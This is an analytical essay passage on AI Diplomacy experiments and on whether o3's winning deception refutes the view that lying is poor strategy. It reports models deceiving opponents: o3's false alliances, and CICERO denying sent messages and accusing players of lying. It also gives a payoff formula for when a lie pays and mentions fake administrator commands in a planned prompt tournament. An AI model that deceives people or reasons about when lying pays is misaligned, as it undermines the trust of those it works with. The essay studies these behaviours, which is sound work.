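Even the basic prompts encouraged aggressive play. They told each model to seek "world domination" and "Expand aggressively", and said of the 18 centres needed to win that "Nothing else will do". They did not tell the models to lie, but the diary prompt asked every turn whether the model intended to keep its agreements, which may have suggested breaking them. In the conference version of the paper, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) write that their framework "intentionally elicits" betrayal, along with alliances,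 negotiation and persuasion. The games show how these models behave in a competitive game they have been told to win, and are weaker evidence of how they behave without that instruction.

Duffy planned a tournament called the Battle of the Bots for September 2025 to test prompts more openly. People would write instructions for a model, which would then play Diplomacy for them, with a $1,000 prize. Duffy said that the entrants would include Diplomacy champions, and he was curious whether they would beat skilled prompt writers or somebody whose model sent out fake administrator's commands. In late November, the podcast notes for Diplomacy Games' *Interview with Alex Duffy* (2025) still included an invitation to register interest. No result is known, so it is unclear whether the tournament took place.

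There are also no known results from AI Diplomacy with models released in 2026. Developers have since replaced the models that played these games, and the newer models may play quite differently.

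## Do the later games contradict Goff's view that lying is bad play?

At first sight, the later games contradict Goff's view. He told Vice that "lies are a poor strategy", yet o3 deceived its rivals and won by far the most launch games of AI Diplomacy. The Claude models won none, and Every says they couldn't abandon their "collaborative instincts even when survival required deception".

These results would refute Goff only if o3 won because it lied, in games similar to the ones he had in mind. The players would need similar tactical skill, opponents would have to remember and punish lies, the scoring would have to be comparable, and there would have to be enough games to rule out luck. The 2025 games don't clearly meet any of these conditions.

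### How CICERO and the later models differ

| | CICERO in 2022 | General-purpose models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between words and moves | Messages start from the moves currently planned | One model writes the messages, diary and orders, which need not agree |
| Training | Human Diplomacy games and self-play | General training, with the game explained in the prompt |
| Opponents | 82 people who did not know about the program | Other models, mostly small ones in the controlled tests |
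| Length | Eight game years | Over 40 game years in one launch game, at most 25 in the controlled tests |
| Scoring | Points for every survivor, with all the points for a solo win | Only a solo win counted at the launch; later tests also scored survival and centres |
| Evidence about honesty | Transcripts, and a parser and players' own labels in later games | Published diary entries, and GPT-4o's labels |

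CICERO succeeded with mostly honest play and o3 with deception, so either policy can win. But these results don't show how each player would have done with the opposite policy. Goff says that CICERO did better as the team made it more truthful, which would be the right comparison, but he gave no figures.

Even CICERO's messages matched its play only loosely over a whole game. Jonathan May, quoted by USC Viterbi, called them "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". Noam Brown, one of CICERO's creators, recalls in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that CICERO sometimes denied having sent an earlier message. When the other player pointed out that the message was still in the chat, CICERO accused them of lying. Brown says such lapses were rare, and that people assumed they were playing someone who was tired, drunk or joking.

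### Skill at choosing moves

o3 may have won mainly because it chose better moves. Duffy and colleagues compared the models' Diplomacy scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match, and o3 came top on both measures. It also coped well with a crowded board. Most models gave more invalid orders as they acquired more units, but o3's errors hardly increased. Its lead over Kimi-K2 was larger when the players could not talk. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won at the launch, reportedly through good execution more than scheming.

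A separate experiment shows how much skill at moves can matter on its own. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model for no-press Diplomacy. A player with many units can have more than 10^64 possible combinations of orders, so DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account:

π(a₁, …, aₖ | s) = π(a₁ | s) · π(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · π(aₖ | s, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

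Here *s* is the position on the board, *k* is the number of units and a₁ is the order for the first unit. The training games came from DipNet, an older Diplomacy program. Xu and colleagues estimated the value of the orders with a version of piKL, the algorithm behind CICERO's planner, and gave the more valuable orders more weight in training.

Xu and colleagues then ran games in which one program faced six copies of another. DipLLM won 22.3% of its games against a range of programs, and CICERO won 20.5%. To save time, neither program searched for better moves during these games. In another test, DipLLM won more than one game in seven against six copies of CICERO that did search. Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed 1.5% of CICERO's training data, but this figure is rough because they estimated CICERO's total from its use of computer chips.

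Because the tests allowed no talk, DipLLM's lead over CICERO is not evidence about negotiation or honesty. The training did, however, greatly improve the model's moves. Against six copies of DipNet, the original language model lost all its centres in 95.7% of games and never won. Choosing orders one unit at a time reduced that share to 53.3%. Adding the special training reduced it to 29.0%, and the model won 25.2% of games. If skill at moves can make this much difference, it could easily hide any effect of honesty in AI Diplomacy.

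DipLLM could also mislead an opponent without sending a message. In one game it played England and CICERO played France. England's armies in Burgundy and Picardy tied down French units while its fleets attacked the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic. England captured Spain by autumn 1910 and later took all of France's territory. Xu and colleagues call this deception, but DipLLM told no lie, so Goff's advice doesn't rule it out.

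Brown won the 2025 world championship in San Francisco, which he discussed with Kaner and Amby (2025) in *Interview with Noam Brown, WDC Champion 2025*. He had doubts about how well general-purpose models played Diplomacy. Shortly before AI Diplomacy launched, he told Latent Space that he had not tested OpenAI's o-series models, which include o3, on the game. He thought it would be "a great benchmark", but his understanding was that the models "don't do very well right now".

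Brown, who works at OpenAI, also described harnesses in general as "a crutch". He would rather have a model play without one and accept bad results until models improve. AI Diplomacy took the opposite approach. Brown was relying on what he had heard about early tests, and he did not discuss whether the models should lie.

If Brown was right about the standard of play, o3's success is easier to reconcile with Goff's advice. Vice argues that lying is useful in casual games because the players aren't skilled enough to find the best moves or plan far ahead. Goff's claim was about what the best human players learn, so lies could work well among weak players and still be a bad habit at a world championship.

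### When a lie pays

Goff's reasoning also depends on victims responding to deception. According to Vice, people found an early version of CICERO difficult to work with because it was so ruthless. Tournament players also meet again at later events, so a lie can hurt them in more than one game.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. It is an illustration, not something Goff has proposed. Suppose a lie gains a player *g* supply centres immediately. With probability *p*, the victim retaliates, which costs the liar *c* centres a turn for the *n* turns left in the game. On average, the lie pays when:

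g > p · c · n

Suppose a lie gains a player three centres, and retaliation makes them lose half a centre a turn. If victims retaliate 80% of the time, the expected loss is 0.4 centres a turn, so the lie gains more than it loses only if fewer than 7.5 turns remain. If they retaliate 20% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.1 centres a turn and the limit rises to 30 turns.

Games in CICERO's league stopped after 1908. With two turns of movement a year, this lie would become worthwhile in spring 1905 if 80% of victims retaliated, and from the first turn if only 20% did. In a game that lasts until 1925, it would become worthwhile in spring 1922 if 80% retaliated, and in spring 1911 if 20% did. A longer game therefore makes honesty more attractive, but the effect is weak if victims rarely retaliate.

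The calculation favours lying in one way, because it attributes the whole gain to the lie. A player could often attack without lying, as Goff recommends. If an honest attack would have gained two centres, the lie added only one, and that centre should be weighed against the extra retaliation the lie provokes. But a victim who loses everything cannot retaliate, and a liar who reaches 18 centres ends the game.

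### Whether the models punish lies

Some of the later models were easy to exploit. Kimi-K2 kept making concessions to o3 while o3 was conquering it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently did not recognise that o3's alliance was false. More generally, Duffy and colleagues found that as models gained power, they increasingly labelled the other players as enemies, while those players' opinions of them remained more neutral.

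The harness may have made lies easier to forget. A model did not see the full record of the negotiations when it wrote its orders, so it had to rely on its own summary. If the summary left out a broken promise, the model might not take that promise into account. The team also found that orders succeeded more often when the prompt omitted the history of past orders. Omitting the history may help a model play accurately, but it also removes the best evidence of who kept their word.

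Some models are more willing to punish than others. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes experiments in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or betray it. OpenAI's models often went back to cooperating after a successful betrayal, and became more forgiving in the final rounds. They were also much less likely to betray a partner near the end, very unlike o3 in Diplomacy.

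Models don't always give way to open aggression either. In the simulated nuclear crises in King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. But an opponent can't miss a nuclear strike, and o3's most successful lies worked because the victim did not notice them. A model that discovered few betrayals would do little to deter lying, even if it punished every one it discovered.

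### Scoring and the number of games

The launch games of AI Diplomacy rewarded only a solo win, so betraying an ally late in the game was more tempting than in CICERO's league. The same rule meant that Claude's attempts to arrange a draw could not succeed, however well it kept its promises.

The later controlled tests rewarded speed. Taking an eighteenth centre in 1925 raised a model's score by only one point, while winning ten years earlier added another ten. Models therefore had little reason to save a betrayal for the last turn, but good reason to conquer quickly.

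The aggressive instructions may also have encouraged o3 to lie. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that prompts alone can turn a model from a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one. o3's lies are therefore weak evidence that it had found lying to be the best strategy.

Claude Sonnet 4's later success against weaker opponents makes it harder to blame Claude's launch defeats on honesty. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the most successful model in the nuclear crisis simulations, with a 67% win rate against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulations, told Axios that the models easily "grasped the potential of deception", so these wins aren't evidence that honesty works.

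Duffy and colleagues tracked broken promises for four models. The most reliable, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the least reliable, Kimi-K2, had almost the same average score. Mistral-Small and both versions of Qwen3 that the team scored did worse than either. These scores show no sign that breaking promises helps or hurts much, but a comparison of only four models with different levels of skill could easily miss a moderate effect.

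A better test would give the same model the same country and the same opponents, and forbid it to lie in half of the games. If the model won one game in seven when forbidden to lie and one in four when allowed to, the researchers would need more than 200 games under each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The launch had far fewer games than that, and none of the published AI Diplomacy experiments made this comparison. Even a clear result might apply only to games between models, and Duffy and colleagues recommend that future tests include human opponents.
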